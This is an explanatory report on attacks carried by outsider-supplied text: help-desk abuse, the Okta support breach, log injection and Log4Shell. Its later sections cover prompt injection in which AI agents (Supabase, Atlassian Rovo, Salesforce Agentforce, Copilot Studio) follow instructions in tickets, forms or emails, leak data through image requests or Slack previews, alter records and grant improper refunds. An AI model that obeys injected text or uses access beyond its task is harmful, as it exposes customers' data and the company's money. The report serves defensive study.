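Many companies also sign their email cryptographically. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes such a signature as a way for a domain's owner to claim "some responsibility" for a message, even if someone else wrote it. According to *DomainKeys Identified Mail* (Hansen), a valid signature does not vouch for the content, even when the signing domain matches the "From" address. A signature on one of the emails to Krebs would therefore have been correct, because the company was responsible for sending the email and the signature would have made no claim about the insult.

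The attacker therefore wrote part of a message that the company sent. Krebs could work this out, but a less experienced reader might think that a newspaper had warned them of a police investigation. The company could avoid the confusion by labeling the subject as text a visitor had entered, or by leaving it out. How much the company's name adds to the deception is uncertain. Crocker wrote in 2021 that there was no evidence that false information about an email's author directly changed what readers did, and invited people to find some.

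Whether the help desk was a confused deputy is also debatable. The company let anyone open a ticket under any address and set the software to reply, so one could argue that the software used its authority as its owner wished, whereas Tymshare never wanted customers to write to the billing file. But a confirmation makes sense only if the person at the address asked for one, and Krebs had not. The attack would have failed if the software had needed his authority to email him, as Hardy's compiler needed the customer's authority to write the notes. On this view, the help desk was a confused deputy in choosing the recipient, and the misleading subject line was a separate problem of attribution.

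Zendesk's two recommendations correspond to these two problems. If a company accepts tickets only from verified users, its confirmations go to people who asked for them, and repeating their own words to them does little harm. If the company only removes the subject line from its confirmations, an attacker can no longer choose what the emails say but can still cause thousands of them to be sent to somebody.

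### What an intruder found in Okta's support system

The 2023 breach of Okta's support system shows what an attacker can gain from reading tickets. The attacker used a stolen username and password to get in, not a malicious ticket. Okta runs other companies' login systems, so its customers' support files can be unusually sensitive.

Okta's support staff routinely asked customers to upload a recording of their browser's activity to help reproduce a fault. Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, explained in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023) that these recordings can contain session tokens, which a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. Anyone with a working token can impersonate that person without a password.

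Two weeks later, Bradbury (2023) gave a fuller account in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, tracing the intrusion to a service account (one used by software rather than a person) that could view and update support cases. An employee had logged in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's password to that profile. Bradbury thought the intruder had most likely compromised the employee's Google account or personal device. Between 28 September and 17 October, the intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers and used tokens from the files to take over sessions at five of those customers.

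The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, one day after the intrusion began. Okta suspected that 1Password had malware or had fallen for a phishing email. Okta then searched its logs for two weeks without finding the downloads. The support software recorded different kinds of events depending on whether someone opened a file through a case or through a general list of files, as the intruder had. On 13 October another customer, BeyondTrust, gave Okta a network address it had linked to the intruder, which led Okta to the service account. Okta disabled the account on 17 October, 18 days after 1Password's report.

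Okta initially said that the breach affected fewer than 1% of its customers, but in late November it revised this to nearly all of them, according to Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023). The intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. When Okta closed the investigation, it announced that an outside forensic company had found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had already identified.

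An attacker who took over a support worker's session through blind XSS could open the same files as the worker, and at a company like Okta those might include keys to other companies' systems. In Okta's case, nobody caused the software to misinterpret a ticket.

### Whose job it was

Several organisations could have prevented each of these incidents, or at least reduced the harm.

| Case | Help-desk vendor | Company using the help desk | Others |
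|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket Trick, 2017 | Verify an address before showing its tickets | Receive tickets at a separate domain; admit staff to chat by invitation | Chat services could ask for better proof of employment than an address |
| Zendesk flaw, 2024 | Refuse to share a ticket on the strength of a forged email | Switch off sharing by copied email | Slack could protect its newer login methods as it had the old one |
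| Zendesk notifications, 2025 | Make abuse harder whatever settings a company chooses | Accept tickets only from verified users; leave their text out of replies | Recipients could do little except delete the emails |
| Okta breach, 2023 | Record every file download in the same way | Protect the service account; remove tokens from uploaded files | Customers could remove tokens before uploading |

In 2017, each organisation could say that its product worked as described. The Next Web reports that the support products De Ceukelaire tested did verify email addresses, though he got around this in two of them, Kayako and Zendesk. Problems also arose when a company connected its own login system, because the help desk accepted addresses that the system might not have verified. The company and the vendor could each assume that the other had handled verification. Slack could reasonably say that its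 customers had decided which domains to trust.

The scope rule had a similar effect in 2024 because it treated forged email as outside Zendesk's responsibility before anyone there had considered what the forgery could do. Zendesk later called the flaw a "supply chain" vulnerability and attributed the risk to the way modern business tools are linked. That fairly describes the route into Slack, but an outsider could read tickets without Slack, and only Zendesk could fix that for all its customers at once.

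Okta initially made customers partly responsible for protecting their tokens by telling them to remove the tokens from recordings before uploading them. Customers could do this, but Okta had asked for the recordings and knew better than most of them what the files contained. It has since changed how long its support system keeps data and introduced a way to tie an administrator's session to a network location, which makes a stolen token less useful elsewhere.

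The people who suffered most from the notifications could not change the settings. A company that accepts unverified tickets makes things easier for its own customers, while the unwanted email goes to strangers. The company's reputation may suffer too, but until that happens it has little reason to add a step to its contact form. Zendesk could have forced the change, but that would have annoyed client companies that wanted anonymous tickets. It mostly left the choice to them, and the abuse returned in December 2025 and again in January 2026. TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign* reports that Zendesk responded with new monitoring and limits, but TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users across the world* describes another wave after that. Discord and Tinder, whose help desks had sent some of the emails to Krebs in October, were among the companies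 affected in January.

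## Log injection

An engineer at Kettle & Crane may trust the web server's log more than a support ticket, although outsiders supply much of the text in both. Log injection means placing content in a log to falsify the record or affect whatever writes or reads the log. An outsider may add false entries to mislead an engineer, attack the program the engineer uses to view the log, or make the logging software do something harmful.

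### False entries

Many logs are plain text files with one event per line. Suppose the shop's log records each failed contact form, with the customer's name at the end of the line. A dishonest customer enters a name followed by a line break and a sentence in the log's usual style. The log now shows "09:14 Contact form failed for N. Lind" and, on the next line, "09:15 Warehouse received returned teapot". Only the first event happened. Staff would have treated the second sentence as a customer's claim if it had arrived in a support ticket, but in the log it looks like the shop's own record.

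MITRE's *CWE-117*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, describes software that builds log messages from outside input without neutralising special characters. In the teapot example, the special character is the line break. *CWE-117* uses the term "log forging" for cases where an attacker adds log entries or changes how a program reads them. Forged entries can hide an intrusion, distort statistics or make somebody else look guilty. An attacker can also corrupt the log file's format so that programs can't process it.

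MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as medium. The one real example it lists is a product flaw that allowed fake log entries with fake timestamps. That example doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw to deceive a company. Successful forgeries would be hard to count anyway, because investigators rely on logs to work out what happened.

### Why logs escape suspicion

Many fields in a company's log come from outsiders, which is easy to forget because the company's own machines write the log and customers can't edit it directly. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, even a network monitor made for security teams ran such text as code.

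Logging software can't be as selective as a contact form, which can reject a name with strange characters in it. Apache Logging Services' *Security*, a page by the team that maintains the logging library Log4j and two similar products, says that the software must accept whatever users supply. If it rejected certain text, an attacker could use that text to disrupt the application. Engineers also want to see strange requests, because they often explain a fault or an attack.

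The developer who decides what to log usually doesn't know which program people will use to read the log. One engineer may open the file in a text editor, while another imports it into a spreadsheet or views it on a web dashboard. Text that is harmless in one of these programs can be dangerous in another.

### Terminals that obeyed the text they displayed

Engineers often read logs in a terminal, a window that displays text and accepts typed commands. Certain sequences of control characters make the terminal change the text's colour, move the cursor or rename the window instead of displaying anything. In February 2003, the security researcher H. D. Moore published *Terminal Emulator Security Issues*, a Digital Defense study of what else these sequences could do.

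Two of the terminal programs Moore tested, Eterm and rxvt, had a feature that let displayed text create files on the user's computer. Several others could copy an attacker's text onto the command line, where it would run if the user pressed Enter. An engineer who connected to a web server and displayed its log could therefore have her own workstation attacked. He also found small bugs that could freeze or crash a terminal, which an intruder could use to keep an administrator from seeing later log entries.

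The attacker first had to get control characters into the log. Moore found that the Apache web server removed them from its access log but not from its error log. Only some of the general logging services on Unix systems removed them. He illustrated the danger with a fictitious case, so the paper is evidence that the attack was possible, but not that criminals were using it.

Every serious problem he described came from a documented feature. He noted that people had known about hostile terminal text for more than ten years. He thought the terminals' developers were mainly responsible and should turn off by default any feature that gave displayed text access to files or commands. Konsole and SecureCRT, which had left out many of the optional features, resisted the main attacks.

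A researcher who repeated the tests twenty years later found flaws in half a dozen terminals, according to InfoconDB's *Terminally Owned*, a summary of his conference talk. Some of the flaws let an attacker run code, although they often needed a second flaw in another program to deliver the attacker's text to the terminal. G-Research's *The Terminal Escapes* describes a flaw in the command-line tool for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. Someone without access to Kubernetes's controls could potentially use the flaw to attack an administrator who had access.

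### Visitor statistics in WordPress

A web dashboard can have the same problem with HTML that a terminal has with control characters. In *Active exploitation of unauthenticated stored XSS vulnerabilities in WordPress Plugins* (2024), Khalsa, Stevens and Mathur of the internet company Fastly reported attacks on two plugins for WordPress, a popular system for building websites. Both plugins recorded information about visitors and displayed it to administrators without making it safe, which let attackers deliver blind XSS through a log.

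WP Statistics recorded the web addresses that visitors requested. Attackers put code in an address and requested it repeatedly so that it would appear among the site's most visited pages. WP Meta SEO listed requests for pages that didn't exist, along with the address of the page each visitor had supposedly come from, and attackers put code in that address. When an administrator opened the list, the code used the administrator's access to create an administrator account and add backdoors to the site's files.

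WP Statistics had more than 600,000 active installations. About 48% ran versions older than the last vulnerable one, so at least 288,000 sites were exposed. WP Meta SEO had only about 20,000 installations, but Fastly saw more than five billion attempts against it from a single network address. That is about 250,000 per installation, so most must have been repeats or have gone to sites without the plugin. The attacks seem to have achieved little. Khalsa and colleagues found few pages containing the code this campaign left behind. They found another tracking script on more than 3,000 pages, but the attackers had registered its domain before any of the flaws became public, so some of those infections may have had other causes.

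WP Statistics had another flaw of this type in September 2025, in how it handled the User-Agent header, which identifies a visitor's browser. *Vulnerabilities protected by our XSS in User-Agent Header firewall rule*, from the security company Wordfence, lists it with seven other plugin flaws, including one in WP Activity Log. Wordfence counted 41,668 blocked attacks of this kind in 24 hours.

### How Log4Shell worked

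The WordPress attacks ran only when an administrator opened the page. Attacks that exploited Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, did not need anyone to read the log, because the software that wrote the log triggered them.

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use for logging. Its lookups feature replaced specially marked references in text with the information they referred to. In July 2013, a member of the public asked the project to support lookups through a Java service that can fetch data and program objects from other computers. The volunteers who ran the project reviewed and accepted the code.

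The library also performed lookups on text submitted by visitors. If an attacker submitted text that referred to a computer they controlled, the company's server could contact that computer, fetch a program from it and run it. The attacker only had to get the text into a log message, perhaps as the username in a failed login. The server could be several systems removed from the public website, as long as a program on it eventually used the library to log the text.

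The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel set up to study major incidents, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that Log4j's developers said automated security tests would not have caught the flaw. The board concluded that a careful review in 2013 by someone who understood the risks of the Java service could have caught it, but that the volunteers didn't have the resources for one. Researchers demonstrated attacks through such lookups at a security conference in 2016, five years before an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4j flaw.

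### The cost of finding every copy

The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on Log4j, and companies had built it into thousands of products, often inside third-party components. Nobody had a list of its users, so many organisations had to search for the library before they could update it. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, equivalent to about 16 people working full-time for a year. The board found that such efforts delayed other work, including fixing other flaws.

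Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it per second. Some came from researchers looking for vulnerable systems, and defenders had trouble telling them apart from criminals. The board was somewhat surprised to find less successful exploitation than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It also warned that nobody had complete figures and that many organisations did not collect any, so the low count may partly reflect poor records.

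The board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. That prediction looks right so far. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and that about 13% of those downloads still had the flaw. *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the share at nearly 12% for 2026 and 10.3% in the latest count. The share was above 99% when the flaw became public, so most of the improvement came early and progress has since been slow.

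Downloads are an imperfect measure of danger because automated systems may download the same copy many times, and an old program that nobody has rebuilt doesn't appear in the figures. Sonatype, which sells information about vulnerable components, blames software that nobody revisits once it works and libraries that come in through other libraries and have no clear owner.

Attackers still use Log4Shell. The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026) describes a months-long intrusion at a Russian software developer, which asked the security company Kaspersky for help in June 2025. The intruders entered through another server, failed to log in to the system that managed the company's virtual machines, and then used Log4Shell to take full control of it. A company that updates only its internet-facing servers remains vulnerable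 to this kind of attack.

*Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on research by the security company Hunt.io, describes a second case. Between May and September 2026, an attacker used Log4Shell against the log management platform Graylog on servers linked to Ukraine's state data exchange. The attacker submitted hostile text as a username and ran commands on at least two servers. One held 6.8 million documents, which the attacker searched for information about users and transactions. Hunt.io found evidence that the attacker had obtained summary figures but not that they had copied the documents.

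### Was Log4Shell log injection?

One reason to call the attack log injection is that an outsider placed text in a log message, and the software that handled the message acted on it. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes it similarly, writing that an attacker could "inject fraudulent messages". Another reason is that a company assessing its exposure would need to find out which text from outsiders reaches its logs, as it would for forged entries.

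CWE-117 concerns software that fails to neutralise text when writing it to a log, but Log4Shell could do damage even if the resulting log was accurate. Removing every line break and control character from visitors' text would not have prevented the attack, because it relied on a lookup feature that could have existed in a library unrelated to logging. Apache Logging Services discusses log injection as a way to hide malicious activity, while its record of Log4Shell attributes the vulnerability to the lookup feature.

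Log4Shell is better described as a library flaw that attackers exploited by log injection. The marks identifying a lookup were arguably special characters that Log4j failed to neutralise, but they were special only because Log4j had made them so, and a developer using the library had little reason to expect that a log message could fetch a program. The damage could be so severe because of the lookup feature, and so many systems were exposed because almost every program that takes input from strangers logs some of it. Attackers would have had far fewer ways to reach the same flaw in a library for printing parcel labels.

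### Keeping fields separate

A structured log stores each event as labelled fields, in a format with strict rules for where each field starts and ends. If a customer's name contains a line break, the break stays inside the name field and can't start a new entry. Apache Logging Services promises to prevent forged entries in its structured formats, but not in its plain-text formats, which it says are for people and not for computers.

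In a strict log format, one forbidden character can make a whole record invalid, whereas in a plain text file it might only look odd. In 2026, Apache Logging Services disclosed flaws of this kind in all three of its products. Depending on the product and its setup, the software either lost the entry or wrote it in a form that other programs had to reject. An attacker who could influence the logged text could therefore make a record of their own activity disappear.

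A company can also lose the protection without noticing. In April 2026, Karwasz announced a log injection flaw in one of Log4j's structured formats (*CVE-2026-34478*). Apache Logging Services explains that an undocumented change in an earlier version had renamed the setting that neutralised line breaks. Administrators who had turned the protection on lost it when they updated the library.

### Neutralising control characters

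Logging software can replace line breaks and terminal commands with visible codes, which preserves the evidence and makes it harmless to display. This would stop the false teapot entry and the attacks on terminals, but not the WordPress attacks or Log4Shell, which used ordinary printable characters. MITRE recommends an encoding that suits the program reading the output, but logging software often can't determine which program that will be.

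Apache Logging Services takes responsibility only for producing correct output in the promised format. The team treats unsafe HTML in its HTML logs as a flaw it should fix. If a terminal or spreadsheet interprets parts of a correct plain-text log as commands, the team leaves the problem to whoever chose to read the log that way. This is reasonable, since a library's developers can't anticipate every program that might read its output, and Moore also wanted the terminals to change. But it leaves engineers unprotected if they don't know that they must guard against such commands when they open the file.

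### Logging text without interpreting it

Log4Shell was possible because Log4j interpreted visitors' text instead of only recording it. The first fix, version 2.15.0, still allowed lookups on that text in some unusual configurations, so the project released another version four days later. Log4j still interprets the template for each message, so Apache Logging Services tells developers to write that template themselves and never build it from a visitor's text.

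This protects the server that writes the log, but the text stays in the record, and the next program still has to handle it safely. A dashboard, for example, must encode it as HTML. An ordinary English sentence passes through all of these defences unchanged, even one aimed at a language model that monitors the log.

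## Prompt injection through support tickets and customer forms

Kettle & Crane could give each support worker an AI assistant that reads tickets on request and uses the worker's own access. Or it could have an agent answer customers directly, using an account the shop set up for it.

An attacker who targets a staff assistant can't see it or its replies, as in blind XSS, and has to wait until an employee asks about the right ticket. But the assistant may then be using the access of someone who can open every customer's account. With a customer-facing agent, the attacker can read each reply and try again immediately, and no employee has to do anything. What the attacker can gain depends on the access the shop gave the agent. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on both kinds of system.

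### A developer asks for the latest tickets

Supabase provides databases for websites and apps. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated how a support ticket could expose private data in a Supabase database. The software developer Simon Willison describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

The attacker filed a ticket containing text written for an AI assistant. Later, a developer at the company used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, to request recent tickets. Cursor connected to the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for language models to use outside data and software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes MCP as an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

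The assistant fetched the tickets and treated the attacker's text as a command. It read a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials that let one online service use another, and copied the contents into the attacker's ticket as a new message. The attacker only had to open the ticket to read the tokens.

The developer's request didn't require the tokens, but the assistant could reach them because its database account was exempt from row-level security, the rules that determine which rows of a table each user may see. Like Tymshare's compiler, the assistant was a confused deputy with far more authority than its task needed. The ticket was more dangerous because a developer looked at it, since a support worker who opened it in an ordinary help desk might have had no access to the tokens.

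Willison notes that most attacks of this kind require the user to have connected several tools, such as one that brings in the attacker's text and another that can send data out. Supabase's connector alone could do everything the attacker needed.

### Supabase's reply

Supabase responded in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, writing that nobody had reported a leak of any customer's data through MCP. It also rejected the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, but acknowledged that the connection in the demonstration had higher privileges. Both sides were right, because the database enforced its rules but those rules did not apply to the account the assistant was using.

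Supabase had already tried to make the model more resistant to prompt injection. Its software wrapped the results of each database query in a warning not to follow any commands in them, and its engineers tested this on less capable models, which are easier to mislead. They also tried using other models to detect dangerous content. The company concluded that these measures reduced the risk "but did not eliminate it".

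Supabase also offered a read-only mode, which its documentation already recommended. It would have blocked the demonstrated attack because the assistant could not have written the tokens into the ticket. Willison credits Supabase for the recommendation but still sees an enormous risk in connecting an assistant to a database this way. He wanted the documentation to warn about these attacks more explicitly. Supabase agrees that prompt injection remains the main concern in read-only mode. An assistant that can't change the database may still have another way to send data out, such as opening a web page.

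Supabase also recommends having a person approve each action. An attentive developer who had asked for a list of tickets might well have wondered why the assistant was trying to read a table of credentials. But Supabase warns that people get tired of approving requests, and that part of a request may be off the screen.

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an AI agent directly to live customer data, and to use a test database instead. A test database would have protected the tokens, but a developer who asks for the latest support tickets presumably wants the real ones. Supabase also recognises that many of its users now build software alone with AI's help, work directly on the live database and have no security team. These users may be the least likely to follow the advice, although they need it most.

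### Tickets in Atlassian's products

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track work, and a help desk called Jira Service Management. In May 2025, it released an MCP server that let its customers' AI assistants work with their Atlassian data. The next month, researchers at the security company Cato Networks published *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025). In the attack it describes, an outsider submits a ticket, and a support engineer uses an AI assistant to process it. The assistant, which has the engineer's permissions, collects internal data and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

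This was also a demonstration, but the employee in it was doing a support engineer's normal job. Supabase could reasonably tell developers to keep their coding assistants away from customers' tickets, but a support engineer's assistant is of little use without access to tickets. Waizel and colleagues suggest that companies block an assistant's attempts to create or change records, or at least raise an alert. Cato's own product can do this.

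In an undated note to customers, Atlassian calls the use of such assistants "a customer-elected action". It acknowledges that AI models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions, and advises giving an assistant as little access as possible and requiring human approval before it changes anything. That approval step would have given the engineer in Cato's demonstration a chance to notice that the assistant was about to copy internal data into an outsider's ticket.

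Atlassian has a harder time treating the risk as the customer's choice when the agent is its own. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a 2026 demonstration against Rovo, the agent that Atlassian builds into its products. An employee uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo sent the contents of tickets and internal documents to the attacker's website without asking for approval. An employee reviewing the conversation later would have seen only the suggested ticket changes.

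Administrators could turn off Rovo's web search, but this didn't stop the attack because Rovo could still open web addresses. PromptArmor, a security company, tested the attack with an uploaded file and named support tickets as another possible source of the instructions, so its test is only indirect evidence about tickets. It reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked it two days later but, according to PromptArmor, did not reply to later messages. The flaw was still unfixed when PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August.

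A customer's text can also reach an assistant through a system that doesn't look like a help desk. Some companies automatically turn support emails into Jira tickets, which developers then read. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of research presented at two security conferences, describes how such a ticket caused Cursor to collect secret keys from a developer's computer and send them to the attacker. The developer didn't know the ticket came from outside. Cursor's makers called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. But a developer may well trust the company's own Jira, as the engineer at Kettle & Crane trusted the log.

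### Repeated repairs to a public form

Salesforce sells software for customer relationship management (CRM), which companies use to keep records of customers and sales. Its Web-to-Lead feature adds a form to a company's public website where potential customers can leave their details. Each submission becomes a record called a lead. Employees can then ask Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, to summarise or process the leads.

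In July 2025, the security company Noma told Salesforce about an attack it named ForcedLeak, which used Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form. The researchers submitted a lead containing instructions, then asked Agentforce about it as an employee might (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*). The agent retrieved information about other leads and put it in the web address of an image. When the image loaded, the request sent the information to the researchers' server.

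Salesforce's content security policy should have prevented this by allowing images only from trusted sites, but one of the trusted domains had expired and anyone could buy it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce recovered the domain. On 8 September, six weeks after the flaw was reported, it began enforcing Trusted URLs, a control that stops agents from sending output to unapproved web addresses.

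Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another attack through a public lead form, in which researchers made Agentforce return CRM data by email. A control on web addresses does little to stop data leaving by email. The researchers had found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, where text in a form could cause the agent to email customer data to an attacker. Both companies had fixed the flaws by April 2026.

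In September, Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, published more Agentforce flaws under the name SalesBleed. An outsider again submitted a lead through the public form. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the attack began when an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead, and that the agent could use other records the employee was allowed to access. In the demonstration, the attack took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The record stayed in the system, so the attack could run again each time someone asked about it.

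Zenity found a way past Trusted URLs, the control that Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak. Data could leave when the employee's browser loaded an image, or when Slack fetched a link preview. Agentforce sometimes showed the employee a message saying it had blocked the content, although the data had already left. News reports call SalesBleed "zero-click" because nobody had to click on a link. An employee still had to ask the agent about the lead, so the attack belongs with those on staff assistants even though it started on a public website.

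Another flaw let the agent post in the company's internal Slack conversations without asking the employee or clearly showing who had triggered the message. An outsider could use this to send employees deceptive messages from a source they trusted.

Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, writes that Salesforce fixed the problem with Trusted URLs on 18 August. According to 三村 (2026), in the Japanese news report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, Zenity confirmed the last of the Slack repairs on 21 September, 16 weeks after reporting the flaws. Agentforce now asks the employee before it posts. 三村 found no sign in public documents that anyone had used the flaws in a real attack.

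The known fixes for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed restrict what an agent can do after it has followed a stranger's instruction. They don't stop it from following one, which nobody has a reliable way to do. Salesforce therefore has to find every route by which data can leave, and researchers keep finding routes it missed.

### An agent that answered any email

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building AI agents. One of Microsoft's published examples was a customer service agent by the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent read incoming emails, looked up the customer and forwarded each request to the right employee. Zenity built a replica and attacked it by email.

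*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) reports that one message caused the agent to send an internal file to the attacker's address, and another caused it to send customer records from a connected Salesforce account. The agent acted on every incoming email without approval, so the data left within seconds. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) confirms that the account was a test environment and that the attack exposed no real customers.

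The agent's job required it to read strangers' emails, look up customers and send messages. But it needed only one customer's record at a time, and it needed to write only to the company's own employees. The replica could retrieve every customer's record and email anyone.

Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft in February 2025. Microsoft classed it as critical, issued a fix in April and paid a bounty of $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain the fix in detail, but Sharbat concluded from further tests that the fix mainly detects and blocks injected instructions. He warns that this isn't enough, because attackers can word the same instruction in too many ways.

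Mitchell also reports a warning from Zenity that more than 3,500 public agents remained open to similar attacks. This figure is probably too high, because *Pwn the Enterprise* gives it as the number of Copilot Studio agents that the researchers found on the internet, not the number they tested. Still, there is evidence that the problem extends beyond replicas. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that De Ceukelaire, the researcher behind Ticket Trick, earned more than $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends by finding flaws in companies' AI agents.

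### The lethal trifecta

These leaks are possible when an AI system has access to private data, reads content from people it shouldn't trust, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of notes from his blog, he argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three. He doesn't think making the model better at recognising attacks is enough, because if 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will keep trying until one does.

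| Case | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase | Support ticket | The company's database | New message in the ticket |
| Cato's test of Atlassian | Support ticket | Data the support engineer could see | The ticket |
| Rovo | Uploaded file | Jira tickets and internal documents | Request to a website |
| ForcedLeak | Public sales form | Sales leads | Image request |
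| SalesBleed, data theft | Public sales form | Leads and customer accounts | Image request or Slack preview |
| Copilot Studio | Email | Internal file and customer records | Email |

The trifecta fits all six cases. It also explains why read-only access would have stopped the Supabase attack, even though the assistant could still have read the tokens and misunderstood the ticket.

Willison says that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. SalesBleed suggests that removing it can be difficult even for a large company that has already tried. Help desks also have to send replies to customers, and in the Supabase and Atlassian demonstrations the stolen data went straight into the attacker's own ticket. A company can't refuse to read customers' messages either. For a support agent, it may therefore be easier to limit the private data, for instance by letting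 the agent see only the records of the customer it is answering.

### Harm without a leak

Suppose Kettle & Crane restricts its agent this way, so that it can read only Nora's order, can't open web addresses and can email only Nora. The agent can still issue refunds. If Nora's text causes it to refund a teapot against the shop's rules, the shop loses money even though no private data has leaked.

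Willison offers the trifecta only as an account of how attackers steal data, so it doesn't cover harmful refunds. A harmful refund needs two conditions: the agent reads a stranger's text, and it can do something the stranger wants. Both conditions also held for the deceptive Slack messages in SalesBleed. A company that checks its agents only for the trifecta could therefore approve one that customers can manipulate into issuing improper refunds.

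*Pwn the Enterprise* describes a demonstration that falls between a leak and a harmful action. The attacker submitted a case through a company's public Salesforce form. When a sales representative asked Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, about open cases, the assistant changed the email addresses in all the customers' contact records to one the attacker had chosen. Einstein sent no data out during the attack, but employees who later emailed customers would send those messages to the attacker.

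Salesforce told the researchers it already knew of the problem and was working on it, but gave no date. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, on 14 August 2025 it began requiring human confirmation before its agents update a customer's contact details. Eleven days later it extended the requirement to other actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. It cited the risk of prompt injection both times.

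How much a confirmation helps depends on who gives it. A sales representative can refuse if the assistant tries to change every customer's email address. When a customer-facing agent asks the customer to confirm, it protects the customer from somebody else's injected text, but it doesn't protect the shop from a dishonest customer, who would readily confirm their own refund.

### A test with profit-seeking customers

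*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, December 2025) reports a test of how often customers could talk an AI agent into concessions it shouldn't make. Zhang wrote 100 messages for ten kinds of service, including airline support, a hotel front desk and a bank's chatbot. Each message used one of five families of manipulation. DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 received the messages along with a description of their role and the rules they had to follow.

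GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also scored each reply from 0 (the agent kept to its rules) to 5 (it fully complied with the manipulation). Zhang counted a score of 4 or 5 as a successful manipulation.

Customers succeeded most often against airline support, about 56% of the time. The hotel front desk followed at 28%, while the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline were between 13% and 17%. The rates for the healthcare portal and the second-hand marketplace were below 7%. Each service had only about ten messages, so these differences may reflect the particular messages and rules Zhang wrote more than the type of service.

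After adjusting for the type of service and the judge, Zhang estimated how likely each model was to give in.

| Model | Estimated success rate for the customer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, so a company can't assume that a newer model will be harder to manipulate. The most successful family of manipulation, which divided a request into parts that looked harmless separately, worked 26% of the time, compared with 10% for the least successful family. Both judges ranked the five families in the same order, which is some reassurance, although each judge also scored its own model's replies. Zhang recommends that such benchmarks include a sample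 checked by people.

The test covered only the agent's first reply. In practice, the success rate could be higher because a customer can keep arguing, or lower because a company may pass difficult cases to an employee. The agents also had no tools, so they could agree to a refund but not issue one, and the results don't measure how much money a company would lose. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

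### When a demand becomes an injection

Zhang classifies all 100 messages as direct prompt injection because the customer addresses the agent in conversation. The label is reasonable, since every message was deliberately manipulative. A real support queue also contains customers who simply ask for more than the rules allow.

Suppose Nora admits that she dropped her teapot and asks for a refund anyway, because it was a present for her mother. Everything she writes is true, but the shop doesn't refund items that customers break. If the agent refunds her, it has made a mistake, but she hasn't attacked anything. Support workers sometimes make the same exception out of kindness or to end an argument.

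Now suppose Nora makes part of her message look like a notice from the shop that extends refunds to breakages, and the agent accepts it as shop policy. The refund costs the shop the same amount, but this time Nora has written the rule as well as the request. Her demand becomes an injection when it changes the agent's rules or role rather than making a request under them.

Imagining that every statement in a message is true helps to identify a lie, but it can't show whether the agent gave a refund out of kindness or because of a false notice. The shop would need to know how the agent used the text, and the reply may look the same in both cases. The model's own explanation may also be inaccurate.

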